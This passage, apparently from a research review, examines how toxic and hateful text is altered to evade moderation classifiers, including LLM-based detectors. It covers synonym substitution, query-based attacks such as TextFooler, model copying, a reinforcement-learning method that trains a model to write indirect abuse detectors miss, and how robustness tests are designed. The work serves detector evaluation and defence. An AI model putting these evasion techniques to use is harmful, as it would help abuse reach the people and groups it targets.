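The benchmark did not run an offence classifier on the restored messages, so its error rates can't be converted into recall. A model could also soften an insult while restoring the text. All 3,600 messages were disguised, whereas most comments on a real platform are not, and a model may mistake a dialect word, a foreign name or an innocent typo for a disguised word. Running the same models on ordinary comments and counting the words they changed unnecessarily would show how often this happens.

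## Replacing words and rewriting sentences

Normalisation has no misspelling to correct when a writer replaces an insult with a different, correctly spelled word or rewrites the sentence around it. But these changes can alter the meaning far more than swapping a letter does. The attacker has to lower the classifier's score while keeping the text insulting, and most published results measure the score much more carefully than they check whether the text is still insulting.

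### Why ordinary synonyms remove the offence

Researchers developed synonym attacks mainly on texts such as film reviews and news articles. The attacker replaces words with others of similar meaning until the classifier changes its label. If "a dull film" becomes "a tedious film" and the classifier labels the review positive, it is wrong, because the reviewer's opinion is the same.

Rusert and colleagues argue that this reasoning fails for offensive language because an ordinary synonym tends to be less offensive than the word it replaces. A thesaurus might turn "clueless muppet" into "uninformed person", which loses most of the contempt.

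Some people make this kind of change to clean up comments. For the dataset *MultiParaDetox* (2024), Russian-speaking crowdworkers rewrote rude texts to remove the insults without changing the content. They could decline a text, and one reason they could give was that removing the insults would change the content too much. Judged only by the classifier's score, a good rewrite from that project would look the same as a successful attack.

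Some insults have no synonym. Wiegand, Kampfmeier and colleagues (2023), in *Euphemistic Abuse*, looked for abusive words that people could paraphrase and ruled out many common ones, such as slurs, because their meaning is not specific enough. "Boring" names a fault that can be described in other ways, whereas a slur mostly expresses hostility. To replace a slur without losing the offence, an attacker needs a word that readers find about as rude but that rarely or never appeared with the label "offensive" in the classifier's training data, and standard dictionaries contain few such words.

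### Finding substitutes in deleted tweets

Rusert and colleagues looked for such words in tweets people had already written. Their attack first chooses a word to replace and then searches for a substitute, checking each attempt against a surrogate classifier.

One of the two methods tried for choosing which word to replace is greedy selection, which starts with the word whose deletion lowers the surrogate classifier's score most. If replacing that word is not enough, it moves on to the word with the next largest drop. Ranking the words takes about one query per word, but it can miss offence that comes from a combination of words.

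The alternative is to choose words by their attention weights. Rusert and colleagues trained a separate BiLSTM that learns how much weight to give each word when it combines the words to classify a text, and the attacker replaces the word that receives the largest weight. Choosing words this way needs no queries to the surrogate, which helps when queries are limited.

The substitutes come from a word embedding, a table that gives every word a vector and places words that occur in similar sentences close together. The attacker tries the 20 nearest neighbours of the chosen word, closest first, stopping at the first one that makes the surrogate label the tweet "not offensive". If all 20 fail, the attacker keeps the one that lowered the score most and moves on to the next word.

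Rusert and colleagues began with a published embedding trained on two billion tweets. To adapt it, they gathered 13 million deleted tweets and removed those that any of four classifiers labelled offensive. They expected the remaining 8.5 million to include abuse that users or moderators had recognised but the classifiers had missed, though they acknowledge that some tweets were probably deleted for other reasons. Further training on these tweets moved evasive words closer to the insults they could replace. Across 59 offensive words, the closest neighbour that got past Perspective ranked 11th on average in the original embedding and 3rd in the tuned one. The misspelling "dispicable", for instance, moved from third-closest neighbour of "despicable" to closest.

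This design has a flaw. The four classifiers that filtered the tweets (NULI, vradivchev, MIDAS and the word list) were also among the five targets of the attack. An attacker with no access to a target could not have removed the tweets that the target flags. The tuned embedding therefore contains some information about the targets that the attacker is not supposed to have.

### How much the classifiers lose

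The table shows the results on OLID for greedy selection with the tuned embedding. Each row is the surrogate used to prepare the tweets, each column is the classifier that received them, and the numbers are losses in percentage points. Rusert and colleagues left out the cases where surrogate and target are the same.

| Surrogate (Rusert and colleagues) | NULI | vradivchev | MIDAS | Perspective | Word list |
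|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NULI | – | 46 | 30 | 31 | 19 |
| vradivchev | 39 | – | 30 | 26 | 18 |
| MIDAS | 18 | 29 | – | 23 | 13 |
| Perspective | 22 | 37 | 28 | – | 13 |
| Average loss | 26 | 37 | 29 | 27 | 16 |

In the worst case, the share of offensive tweets caught by the vradivchev classifier fell from 69% to 23%, a loss of about 110 of 240 tweets. Rusert and colleagues calculate accuracy on offensive tweets only. Accuracy over the whole test set would have fallen by only about 13 points. The paper's headline claim of a degradation of "more than 50%" refers to relative decline, and by that measure vradivchev's 46-point drop is 67%.

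The word list's detection rate fell the least. After the attack, it still caught 38% of offensive tweets on average, about as many as MIDAS (37%) and more than NULI (35%) or vradivchev (32%). The attack does not use the list, so it removes a listed word only if that word also affects the surrogate's output. The test leaves out false alarms, so these results do not show that a word list is the better detector.

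Tuning the embedding made little difference to evasion. With the untuned version, the average losses were 22 points for NULI, 37 for vradivchev, 32 for MIDAS, 29 for Perspective and 21 for the word list. The deleted tweets made the attack stronger only against NULI. Tuning probably matters little because the search can go through all 20 neighbours, so it finds an evasive word whether it ranks 3rd or 11th. The tuned embedding should reduce the number of queries and may offer closer substitutes, but the attack can produce large losses without it. The flaw in the filtering therefore does little to weaken the main result.

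On OLID, attention selection lowered scores less than greedy selection did. With the tuned embedding, NULI dropped 17 points on average, MIDAS 19 and Perspective 16. Only vradivchev, which dropped 35, fell about as much as it did under greedy selection.

#### Which surrogates transfer best

Tweets prepared against NULI caused the largest average loss in other classifiers, at 32 points, followed by those prepared against vradivchev (28), Perspective (25) and MIDAS (21). These averages cover different targets, and NULI's includes the easiest one, vradivchev, which vradivchev's own average excludes. On the three targets they share, NULI leads vradivchev by only 27 to 25. NULI's lead over MIDAS holds on their shared targets, at 32 to 22.

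Rusert and colleagues credit BERT's use of context for this. The attack's stopping rule could also contribute, because the attack ends as soon as the surrogate labels a tweet harmless. If that happens after only a few changes, a different classifier may still catch the tweet. An attacker might do better by changing a few more words, but the study did not test this.

#### SOLID and Reddit

On SOLID, the average losses were much larger, from 41 to 54 points, but the classifiers also caught far more of these tweets to begin with.

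| Average over surrogates (Rusert and colleagues) | NULI | vradivchev | MIDAS | Perspective | Word list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLID, % caught before and after | 61 → 35 | 69 → 32 | 66 → 37 | 68 → 41 | 54 → 38 |
| SOLID, % caught before and after | 96 → 52 | 93 → 39 | 99 → 56 | 97 → 54 | 82 → 41 |
| Relative loss, OLID | 43% | 54% | 44% | 40% | 30% |
| Relative loss, SOLID | 46% | 58% | 43% | 44% | 50% |

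The four learned classifiers lost about the same share of their original scores on both test sets, so their larger absolute drops on SOLID mostly reflect higher starting scores. Only the word list lost a clearly larger share on SOLID.

Rusert and colleagues also rebuilt NULI and MIDAS on Reddit comments, some of which moderators had removed. NULI, the BERT classifier, lost 37 to 42 points and MIDAS lost 25 to 35, so NULI was now the weaker one. Greedy selection no longer had a clear advantage, since attention selection did more damage to MIDAS. The test is not purely about offensive language, because moderators remove comments for many reasons, and one successful alteration changed "trump" to "trum". Still, a ranking of classifiers or selection methods based on 240 tweets may not hold on other data.

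### What readers made of the altered tweets

Rusert and colleagues checked whether altered tweets stayed readable and kept their meaning, using 50 tweets from SOLID that had been altered with the tuned embedding. Three crowdworkers rated the readability of each altered tweet, others rated the originals, and three more compared the two versions. By majority vote, 70% of the altered tweets were easy to read, compared with 74% of the originals. Only 62% conveyed the same meaning as the original, and another 34% conveyed part of it.

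The attack thus reduces readability only a little but changes much of the meaning. In one tweet, the insult "a shameless pig" became "a self-promotion baboon", which the readers judged to be partly the same. In another, "triple threat" became "triple approach". An embedding produces such errors because it groups words by the sentences they appear in, and words that fit the same sentence can have different meanings.

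With a sample of 50 tweets, the true share that keeps its full meaning could plausibly be anywhere from about 48% to 75%. It is also unclear how many of these tweets evaded a classifier. If tweets that kept their meaning were as likely to evade NULI as those that didn't, they would account for about 27 of the 44 points it lost on SOLID. The real number is probably lower, because a tweet that has lost its insult should evade the classifier more easily.

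Several of the substitutes are misspellings, such as "discusting" for "vile". They come from real tweets, not from a program that scrambles letters, but a spelling checker could still correct some of them. Rusert and colleagues conclude that text cleaning can't easily stop their attack, but they don't report testing spelling correction against it. Their conclusion is more convincing for substitutes that are ordinary words, like "baboon".

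### Synonyms in longer hate speech

Ordinary synonym attacks work better on longer offensive texts than the argument above suggests. In *HATEBENCH*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2025) had six language models write about 34 identity groups and labelled 7,838 of the texts by hand as hateful or not. They then attacked 120 hateful texts that three detectors had all caught: Perspective, OpenAI's Moderation service and TweetHate, a transformer trained on tweets.

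The attacks query the target classifier directly and read its scores. DeepWordBug misspells the most influential words, and TextBugger uses either typos or synonyms. PWWS takes synonyms from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. TextFooler looks for words of similar meaning that also fit the surrounding sentence. The paraphrase attack uses a small language model, BLOOMZ-3B, to rewrite the whole text.

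Three authors then judged whether a sample of the altered texts still attacked the same group and was hateful. The table shows the results for Perspective. The last column is the success rate multiplied by the share still hateful, which estimates how often an attack produced a hateful text that Perspective missed.

| Attack on Perspective (Shen and colleagues) | Success rate | Queries per text | Still hateful | Missed and still hateful |
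|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | 78% | 126 | 76% | 59% |
| TextBugger | 85% | 194 | 85% | 72% |
| PWWS | 93% | 504 | 71% | 67% |
| TextFooler | 97% | 329 | 73% | 71% |
| TextFooler, identity words unchanged | 85% | not reported | 95% | 81% |
| Paraphrase | 82% | 19 | 35% | 29% |

TextFooler has the highest success rate, but its lead over TextBugger disappears when texts that became harmless after rewording are excluded. Each percentage in the "still hateful" column is based on at most 30 texts, so small differences mean little.

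The synonym attacks mostly failed to preserve hate when they changed the words that name the targeted group. Detectors react strongly to these words, so an attack that targets influential words often changes them, and the altered text may no longer refer to a particular group. Shen and colleagues therefore barred TextFooler from changing them. This lowered its success rate against Perspective by 11 points but raised the share of texts that were both missed and hateful from 71% to 81%, so success rate alone would have ranked the better version lower.

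The length of the texts probably explains why so much hate survived. The texts that the models wrote for this dataset average 66 words, and TextFooler changed only about 12% of the words in each text it attacked. A paragraph of stereotypes remains hateful after a few substitutions, but a tweet with a single insult may not, because the attacker usually has to replace the insult itself. Substitutions can also damage the wording of the longer texts. In an example from Shen and colleagues, the noun "assurance" replaces the adjective "trustworthy".

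#### Copying the detector first

A platform could easily notice a few hundred nearly identical queries per text, so Shen and colleagues also attacked a copy of each detector. To make the copy, they collected the detector's outputs on several thousand texts and trained a transformer to reproduce them. They then ran TextFooler against the copy, so each reworded text needed only one query to the real detector.

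The best copies agreed with their targets on 94% to 96% of ordinary texts. But texts that fooled these copies almost every time fooled Perspective in only 47% of cases, Moderation in 33% and TweetHate in 50%. Two models can agree on most ordinary texts and still make different errors, and an attack is designed to find the copy's errors.

The claimed saving in queries also leaves out those used to train the copy. Training took verdicts on about 5,800 texts, as many queries as a direct TextFooler attack on Perspective needs for about 18 texts. Copying is therefore worthwhile for a campaign of hundreds of messages but hardly for a single comment. The transfer rates may also be somewhat inflated, because the copies' training data came from the same collection as the 120 test texts and would have included about four in five of them.

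### Training a model to write indirect abuse

Paraphrasing needed the fewest queries of all the attacks in HateBench, but only 35% to 44% of the rewritten texts were still hateful across the three detectors. The paraphraser was a small model with a one-line instruction, which may make for a weak attack. In *Harder to Defend*, Kang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a model specifically to write toxic Chinese comments that detectors miss. They intend their method, CITA, for testing detectors and producing training data, not for use on real platforms.

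The method has three stages. First, Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, learns to write harmful replies from 12,242 pairs of a discussion topic and a toxic post. Reinforcement learning then trains it to use more indirect wording, such as "his keyboard is probably busier than his brain", which contains no abusive word. Finally, four smaller models disguise the result, for example by using characters that sound alike or by replacing a word with an emoji, as with "brain" in the example above.

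The second stage works by rewarding good replies. For a reply y to a topic q, the reward is a weighted sum:

r = λ₁ · r_evade(y) + λ₂ · r_quality(y, q)

The evasion term is 1 if a training detector labels the reply safe and −1 if it labels the reply toxic. For the quality term, a language model scores the reply from 1 to 5 on how harmful, indirect and natural it is and how well it avoids obvious abusive words. The method rescales this score s to (s − 1)/4, which lies between 0 and 1.

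Kang and colleagues then removed each term in turn. When they rewarded evasion alone, human annotators judged only 9.6% of the replies toxic, compared with 53% for the quality term alone and 78% for both terms. Rewarding evasion alone gave the model no incentive to keep its replies offensive, and it learned that the easiest way to get past a detector was to write something irrelevant, odd or harmless. Replacing words with mild synonyms has the same problem, although this system is much more powerful.

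#### Reading the 69% figure

Kang and colleagues tested seven detectors and report an average attack success rate of 69.48% for the full method. They define this rate as the share of toxic texts that a detector labels safe, whereas most studies count only texts whose earlier version the detector had caught. Because detectors also miss some ordinary toxic posts, this rate alone does not show how much the method helps texts evade detection.

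| Share of toxic texts missed (Kang and colleagues) | Tencent moderation | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 | DeepSeek-R1 | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posts from the dataset ToxiCN | 83% | 49% | 50% | 20% | 52% |
| Posts from the dataset SCCD | 86% | 64% | 62% | 32% | 60% |
| Replies after stage 1 | 84% | 71% | 56% | 34% | 60% |
| Replies after stage 2 | 90% | 79% | 67% | 42% | 68% |
| Full method, with disguises | 92% | 79% | 69% | 42% | 69% |

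The seven detectors already missed 52% to 60% of the toxic posts in five public datasets before the posts were altered, so the full method raises the miss rate by 10 to 17 points, not 69. Some of the misses on unaltered posts may also reflect different definitions of "toxic."

Most of the increase comes from indirect wording, which adds almost 9 points to the average. The disguises add about 1 more and make no difference to DeepSeek-R1. They also lower human ratings of the comments' naturalness from 4.20 to 3.59 out of 5, while harmfulness stays high at 3.97.

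The gain from indirect wording depends on the kind of abuse the model started from. In the second stage, GPT-5.4's miss rate rose from 60% to 83% for replies based on sarcastic posts, but only from 44% to 51% for those based on direct attacks. The training thus helped least when the source was an open insult, which is closest to the situation of a user whose comment, such as "you clueless muppet", is blocked.

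#### Using the texts for defence

Kang and colleagues also trained a detector with their generated texts as the toxic examples and ordinary posts as the harmless ones. Its average accuracy on the five public test sets was 91.97%, compared with 90.83% for the same model trained on a balanced mixture of the five datasets.

This advantage comes mainly from one test set. On SCCD, a collection of cyberbullying sessions, the new detector scored 93.7% and the mixture 84.9%. The new detector was slightly better on two other sets but worse on COLD (88.8% against 90.8%) and on CNTP (94.5% against 98.5%), which contains disguised expressions. Without SCCD, the mixture would be ahead by about 0.8 points. The result supports the claim that generated abuse is useful extra training data. It does not show whether the new detector would withstand CITA, because the test sets contain public posts rather than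 fresh CITA output.

### Whether veiled abuse is still the same message

The surest way to evade a detector that looks for abusive words is to write abuse without them. *Understanding Abuse* (2017), a typology of abusive language, distinguishes explicit abuse, which is unambiguous in its potential to be abusive, from implicit abuse, which does not immediately imply or denote abuse. When an attacker rewrites explicit abuse as implicit abuse, it is easy to confuse whether the new text is offensive with whether it says the same thing as the original. If the new text is offensive and the classifier's rule covers veiled insults, as OLID's does, letting it through is an error. But the attacker has got the original message past the classifier only if the new text says the same thing.

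HateBench and CITA mainly check whether a text is offensive. A rewritten text could pass the HateBench check while making a different hateful claim about the same group. The first two stages of CITA produce a new reply to a topic rather than rewriting a given insult, so there is no original message to preserve. Rusert and colleagues asked readers to compare meanings, but did not ask separately whether the altered tweet was still offensive.

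When an insult names a specific fault, people can remove the abusive words and still keep it abusive. Wiegand and colleagues gave crowdworkers 97 openly abusive sentences, such as "You are boring", and asked for paraphrases without any abusive word. One answer was "You inspire me to fall asleep". The researchers checked that each paraphrase matched its original. Five other people, who had not seen the original, then judged whether the paraphrase was abusive, and the team counted it as abusive only if a majority agreed. The final collection has 640 such sentences, which keep the target and the accusation of the originals.

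A user forced to veil an insult loses part of what the original comment expressed. Wiegand and colleagues call these sentences euphemistic because people perceive them as less harsh than the open versions. The writer can also deny having meant any harm, which is harder after "you are boring". A veiled insult may still hurt its target and break the rules. An insult that is little more than hostility, however, may contain no accusation to hint at.

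Language models often lose the meaning when they turn openly hateful text into implicit hate. In *Causality Guided Representation Learning for Cross-Style Hate Speech Detection*, Zhao, Patwa and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 rewrite 1,000 openly hateful tweets as implicit ones, with instructions to keep the intent and the target. Only 375 (37.5%) remained after people checked whether the meaning had survived. That is close to the 35% to 44% of paraphrases that stayed hateful in HateBench, although the two studies checked for different things and used models of very different sizes. Both used models that are now several years old, so newer ones may keep more of the message.

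The 375 surviving tweets were hard for detectors trained only on open hate. HateBERT, a version of BERT trained further on abusive text, reached a macro F1 of 0.56. Zhao and colleagues' own model, CADET, which is designed to separate a writer's intent from their style, reached 0.76. These scores are stronger evidence than a raw success rate because people had confirmed that the tweets kept their meaning. However, the screening kept only about the best third of the rewrites, so the scores don't show what an attacker would get from a single attempt.

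Whether a veiled text is abusive can depend on its context. In one example from Kang and colleagues, the topic is whether female graduates face discrimination when they look for work. After the first stage, the model replies that recruiters stop answering once they see that an applicant is a woman, which reads more like a complaint about discrimination than an attack on women. After the second stage, it replies that they picked only the prettiest female student, which could be a sneer at her or a criticism of the employer. The sound-alike disguise then changes "female student" to "student surnamed Lü", which removes the reference to women. The human raters judged harmfulness from both the topic and the reply, but the detectors received only the reply.

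## How robustness is measured

How robust the NULI classifier appears depends on the test. In tests by Rusert and colleagues, adding "love" to offensive tweets did not lower its recall, while a word-replacement attack that could query NULI itself brought recall close to zero. To interpret either result, a reader needs to know which texts the testers altered, how many attempts they had, and whether the altered texts kept their meaning.

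### What a drop leaves out

A drop in performance is hard to interpret without the starting level. A classifier whose recall falls from 90% to 60% loses more points than one that falls from 40% to 20%, but a smaller share of the texts it originally caught. An operator would prefer the first anyway, because it still catches three times as many offensive texts. The small relative drop of the recurrent models in Yu and colleagues' Korean tests is therefore hard to judge without their scores before the attack.

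Another problem with relative drops in macro F1 is that a program that flags nothing still scores 0.42 on OLID. A classifier that falls from 0.80 to 0.42 has lost its entire advantage over such a program, but its relative drop is only 48%. If the classifier stopped flagging anything, its recall would drop by 100%.

Macro F1 also depends on whether the tester alters the harmless texts. In the earlier example of 100 offensive and 200 harmless texts, altering only the offensive ones lowered macro F1 from 0.80 to 0.71. If the tester also misspells the harmless texts and the classifier flags 30 of them instead of 10, macro F1 falls to 0.65, even though the classifier catches the same number of offensive texts.

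A test that alters only offensive texts closely resembles real attacks, because people who write harmless comments have no reason to disguise them. But it can't show whether a classifier recognizes misspelled insults or flags everything misspelled. For this reason, the dataset DynEscape, introduced in *ContiGuard* (2026), includes non-toxic texts altered in the same ways as the toxic ones.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SinoGlyphBench*, measured both kinds of error on Chinese text. They split characters into their visible parts, or swapped those parts for look-alike symbols from other scripts, and gave 12 language models each text in its original and altered form. With the altered texts, the share of harmful texts that the models missed rose by 6.1 percentage points, and the share of harmless texts that they wrongly flagged rose by 4.7 points. Testing only harmful texts would not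 have revealed the second increase.

The pairs also show how many individual decisions changed. Accuracy over four categories fell by 5.0 points, but only 75.7% of the initially correct decisions stayed correct. A model that started at 60% accuracy, for example, would lose about 15 points from decisions that became wrong and gain about 10 from decisions that became right. These gains offset real failures in the average, although correcting an error because the text is now garbled is hardly a sign of robustness.

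### Fixed alterations, searches and the number of attempts

Adding "love" is a fixed alteration, which applies one rule to every text and sends each result to the classifier once. A search tries many versions of a text and keeps one that works. Fixed alterations are cheap and easy to repeat, and they suit the question of how a classifier copes with users who don't probe it. Against users who do, they can give far too favourable a picture. The classifier withstands a search on an offensive text x only if every version x′ that the attacker tries still reaches the threshold:

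min s(x′) ≥ τ

Suppose a tester applies ten alterations, one at a time, to 100 texts that the classifier catches. Each alteration makes the classifier miss a different ten texts, so recall is 90% each time. An attacker who can try all ten alterations on each text can get all 100 past the classifier.

An attack's success rate is hard to interpret without a query count, because each additional query gives the attack another chance to succeed. In HateBench, for example, paraphrasing succeeded less often than TextFooler against Perspective, but it used 19 queries per text while TextFooler used 329. Comparing the two at the same number of queries would show which works better for a user who can make only a limited number of them.

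A query count should also specify which classifier receives the queries. Rusert and colleagues' greedy attack can need about 80 queries to replace three words in a 20-word tweet, but it sends them all to the surrogate. The target receives only the finished tweet, so a platform that monitors for repeated attempts would not detect the earlier queries.

### Evasion and meaning on the same texts

Suppose that 40% of altered texts evade a classifier and that, in a separate check, readers find that 62% keep their meaning. Only texts that do both are successful attacks, and the two percentages leave their number almost completely open. Out of 100 texts, 38 have lost their meaning. If all 38 are among the 40 that evade the classifier, only 2 attacks succeed. If all 40 evading texts are among the 62 that kept their meaning, 40 succeed. For an evasion rate e and a meaning rate m, the general rule is

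max(0, e + m − 1) ≤ share that does both ≤ min(e, m)

Multiplying the rates gives 25%, but this assumes that whether an alteration evades the classifier is unrelated to whether it preserves the tweet's meaning. That is unlikely, because an alteration can evade the classifier by removing the insult. The 62% comes from crowdworkers who checked the tweets altered by Rusert and colleagues.

A small study can narrow the range. If readers judge whether each of 200 randomly sampled altered texts kept its meaning, and the tester records whether each one evaded the classifier, the share that did both is known to within about 6 points. Readers could also judge only the texts that evaded the classifier. Multiplying the share of those that kept their meaning by the evasion rate then gives the share of all altered texts that did both.

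How readers make the judgement also matters, because someone who sees the original next to the altered text can easily read the insult back into it. *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity*, a 2025 paper on disguised Korean, describes a stricter check. Three native speakers restored 500 disguised texts to plain form, and their versions scored in the 90% range on similarity to the originals. Wang and colleagues had two people identify single altered characters, and they were correct 99.13% of the time. This shows that the characters are legible, but someone scrolling past a whole sentence of them may make less effort to read it.

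### Test suites built case by case

*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) tests classifiers on newly written texts instead of altered versions of an existing set. Each of its 29 tests covers one ability, such as recognising a threat or leaving a quotation of hate unflagged. The researchers drew candidate tests from earlier research and interviews with 21 employees of 16 organisations that work on online hate, and kept those for which they could write cases with a clear right answer. Eighteen tests contain hateful texts, and the other 11 contain harmless texts that resemble them.

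A program generates most of the test cases by filling templates such as "I hate [group]" with each of seven groups. A harmless counterpart differs from the hateful version as little as possible, as in "I love [group]". Five annotators labelled every case. Röttger and colleagues removed the 22 cases on which fewer than four annotators agreed with the intended label, and all others made from the same templates, leaving 3,728 cases.

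Five tests use altered spelling. The table shows the percentage of correct classifications by two BERT models, trained on different collections of tweets, and by two commercial services.

| Test cases (Röttger and colleagues) | BERT, first training set | BERT, second training set | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain statements of hatred | 89 | 91 | 99 | 8 |
| Neighbouring letters swapped | 70 | 59 | 89 | 11 |
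| Letter missing | 59 | 48 | 74 | 0 |
| Space between words missing | 68 | 51 | 80 | 14 |
| Spaces between letters | 44 | 38 | 74 | 23 |
| Numbers for letters | 48 | 44 | 68 | 16 |
| All harmless cases | 36 | 49 | 48 | 87 |

SiftNinja does better on four of the five spelling tests than on plain statements of hatred. Judged only by how much its accuracy drops on the spelling tests, it would be the most robust of the four models, although it detects almost no hate speech. The two BERT models have the same architecture, so the gap of up to 17 points between them on the spelling tests must come from their training, mainly the data. A difference of that size between models is therefore weak evidence about architecture when their training data also differ.

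Perspective scores highest on each of the five spelling tests, but these contain only hateful texts, so a program that flags everything would score 100%, and Perspective wrongly flagged more than half of the suite's harmless cases. The tests also have less variety than their 133 to 173 cases suggest, because inserting seven groups into one template produces seven nearly identical sentences. Röttger and colleagues warn that a good result shows only the absence of a particular weakness.

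*Hatemoji* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) presents a suite of 3,930 test cases for emojis and pairs hateful cases with several variants. One variant changes the target to something harmless ("I hate pizza"), another reverses the sentiment, and a third removes the emoji or replaces it with words. Perspective caught 98% of statements that named the hated group in words but only 14% of those that used an emoji for the group.

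Results on harmless variants are as informative as results on hateful ones. Perspective caught 94% of the hateful statements in which an emoji replaced a threatening verb, but it also wrongly flagged 80% of the harmless statements made by using a friendly emoji instead. It apparently responded to the name of the group and ignored the emoji. In another test, where emojis or numbers replaced letters, a research model with little emoji training caught 85% of the hateful statements but also flagged a third of the similarly disguised harmless ones, such as "I hate dogs".

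Newer suites mostly add languages. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) covers ten and adapts the spelling tests to Arabic and Chinese writing. *SGHateCheck* (2024) has spelling tests for Singlish, an English-based language of Singapore, and tests Mandarin written in Pinyin, its Latin-letter spelling. *GPT-HateCheck* (2024) uses a language model to write more varied cases but omits the spelling tests because its designers did not consider them specific to hate speech. Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues (2026) cover Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese in *SEAHateCheck*, with 22 tests for each language. They report omitting spelling variations to simplify translation, although another passage of their paper lists such tests for three of the four languages. High scores on suites without spelling tests do not show whether a classifier can detect insults with disguised spelling.

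SinoGlyphBench adds control over which part of the text changes. Wang and colleagues marked the words that decide the label, such as an insult, and altered those words, the rest of the text, or both. In a subset of 157 texts, both parts had the same number of alterable characters. Altering the decisive words harmed the models' performance more than altering the surrounding text, so odd-looking text alone does not fully explain the models' errors. The texts come from existing Chinese toxicity datasets and are harder to label than HateCheck's templates. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the two annotators initially scored 0.33, compared with 0.93 for HateCheck's five.

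### Raising the number of altered words

Most tests measure evasion at one or two strengths of alteration. Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026), in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, increased the strength one word at a time and measured comprehension as they did so. Algospeak is wording that people use to evade automated moderation while still being understood by other people.

The researchers wrote 20 sentences of COVID-19 misinformation, each 10 to 15 words long. GPT-4o identified the six words in each sentence that mattered most to its verdict, and a researcher then altered one to five of them, starting with the most important. Each of seven alteration strategies produced five versions of each sentence, for a total of 20 × 7 × 5 = 700 items.

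Seven language models judged whether each item was misinformation. In a separate task, the same models tried to restore the altered words, and the researchers counted a restoration as correct if it was at least 95% similar to the original. They then fitted a logistic curve to the results for each strategy and model. For detection, it can be written as

share detected = 1 / (1 + e^(k(d − d₀)))

where d is the number of altered words, k sets how steeply detection falls, and d₀ is the number at which it reaches 50%. For GPT-4o-mini and code words, k is 1.48 and d₀ is 2.71. The curve starts at 98% for the unaltered sentences and falls to 93%, 74%, 39% and 13% for one to four code words. About 2.7 code words therefore halve detection.

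| Strategy, GPT-4o-mini (Fillies and colleagues) | Altered words that halve detection | Altered words that halve comprehension |
|---|---|---|
| Code words | 2.7 | 0.8 |
| Emojis | 3.8 | 1.5 |
| Respelling into a known word | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| Abbreviations | 4.3 | 4.1 |
| Paraphrase | 4.4 | 0.8 |
| Sound-alike spelling | more than 5 | more than 5 |
| Respelling into an unknown word | more than 5 | more than 5 |

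Code words stopped GPT-4o-mini from understanding the sentences well before they stopped it from detecting the misinformation. With a single code word, it restored the original sentence in only 40% of cases but still detected nearly all of the misinformation. Within the five levels, only respelling into a known word halved detection before it halved comprehension, and the margin was narrow. If human readers understood code words only as well as GPT-4o-mini does, code words would be a poor way to get a message past it.

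Human readers probably differ from the model most on code words, because people who use a code word every day understand it immediately, whereas the model had to guess. Fillies and colleagues expect the threshold to depend on what the participants already know in common, and they call for experiments with people. Their measure of comprehension may also be too strict for paraphrases, because a reader can understand a paraphrase without guessing the exact word it replaced.

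Misinformation also differs from abuse. A statement about masks is false because of what it claims, and replacing "mask" with a code word may remove that claim from the literal sentence. An insult depends more on tone and word choice, so the figure of 2.7 code words cannot be applied to insults. The figure is also uncertain, because each curve summarises 20 sentences at six levels and the paper's appendix gives 3.7 for the same model and strategy. For the other six models, the appendix gives halfway points between 1.7 and 2.7 code words.

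Fillies and colleagues also propose a formula for the number of words an attacker should alter, which is the number that maximises comprehension × (1 − detection). The formula multiplies two averages, so it has the same weakness as multiplying the rates of evasion and preserved meaning. The versions of a sentence that people understand may be the ones that the detector flags.

### What a defence has to show

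A defence can raise recall on disguised insults by making the classifier more likely to flag any odd spelling. Suppose a site's comments include 60 disguised insults and 1,000 harmless comments with unusual spelling. A new cleaning step raises the share of disguised insults caught from 40% to 80%, so the classifier catches 24 more. If the step also raises the false alarm rate on the oddly spelled harmless comments from 5% to 10%, it adds 50 false alarms. Testing only on disguised insults would show that recall doubled but would not measure the added false alarms.

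False alarms on clean text would not reveal the new errors, which affect people who write in dialect, in a second language or in a hurry. The test therefore needs harmless texts with natural misspellings and, ideally, harmless texts altered in the same way as the offensive ones.

The attack must also change, because a defence that stops an old attack may fail against one designed to get around it. For example, mapping characters by their Unicode names undid most of VIPER's damage, but an attacker who knew about the mapping could choose look-alikes that it misses. In an adaptive attack, the tester gives the attacker the whole system, including the cleaning step, allows at least as many queries as before, and lets them design alterations for the system's weakest part. People still have to read the new texts to confirm that they keep their meaning.

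A fixed set of difficult texts can't replace testing each detector against new rewordings. DynEscape contains altered texts that got past existing detectors, including a version of Llama 3 with safety training. A detector used for this selection catches none of the toxic texts that got past it, so almost any other detector will look better on them. Once a new detector is in place, users will try other texts too.

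Kirk and colleagues came closer to an adaptive test. They asked ten trained annotators to write texts with emojis that a model would misclassify, retrained the model on the results, and had the annotators attack the new version. The annotators fooled the first model with more than 60% of their entries. This rate fell by 24 percentage points after the first retraining, but by only 1 more after another round. The model from the first retraining classified 88% of cases in the fixed suite correctly, yet the annotators still fooled it with more than a third of their entries. This is not an attack success rate in the usual sense, because the annotators wrote new statements instead of disguising given ones, and their entries included harmless texts that the model wrongly flagged.

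### Figures that nobody can check after Perspective closes

Many of the English-language tests described so far use Perspective as a target, which Jigsaw will run only until 31 December 2026. After that, nobody will be able to repeat those tests or try new attacks on it.

Tests of Perspective were already difficult to repeat exactly, because Jigsaw retrained the model without giving users fixed versions. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a widely used collection of sentence openings, with a later version of the service. According to Hartmann and colleagues, about 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, which reduced the number labelled toxic by 49%. Rusert and colleagues' greedy attack reduced Perspective's detections on OLID by 40%. The two results come from different texts, but they show that an update can change labels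 about as much as an attack can.

Before-and-after comparisons within one study are meaningful if the model did not change between the two measurements. Comparisons across years are much weaker. Röttger and colleagues tested Perspective in December 2020 using its identity attack score, while Rusert and colleagues used its general toxicity score in a paper published in 2022. A difference between their results could come from the texts, the score or the version of the model.

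Hartmann and colleagues also point out that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit its documentation did not mention. In tests on longer texts, the model may not have received some of the altered words.

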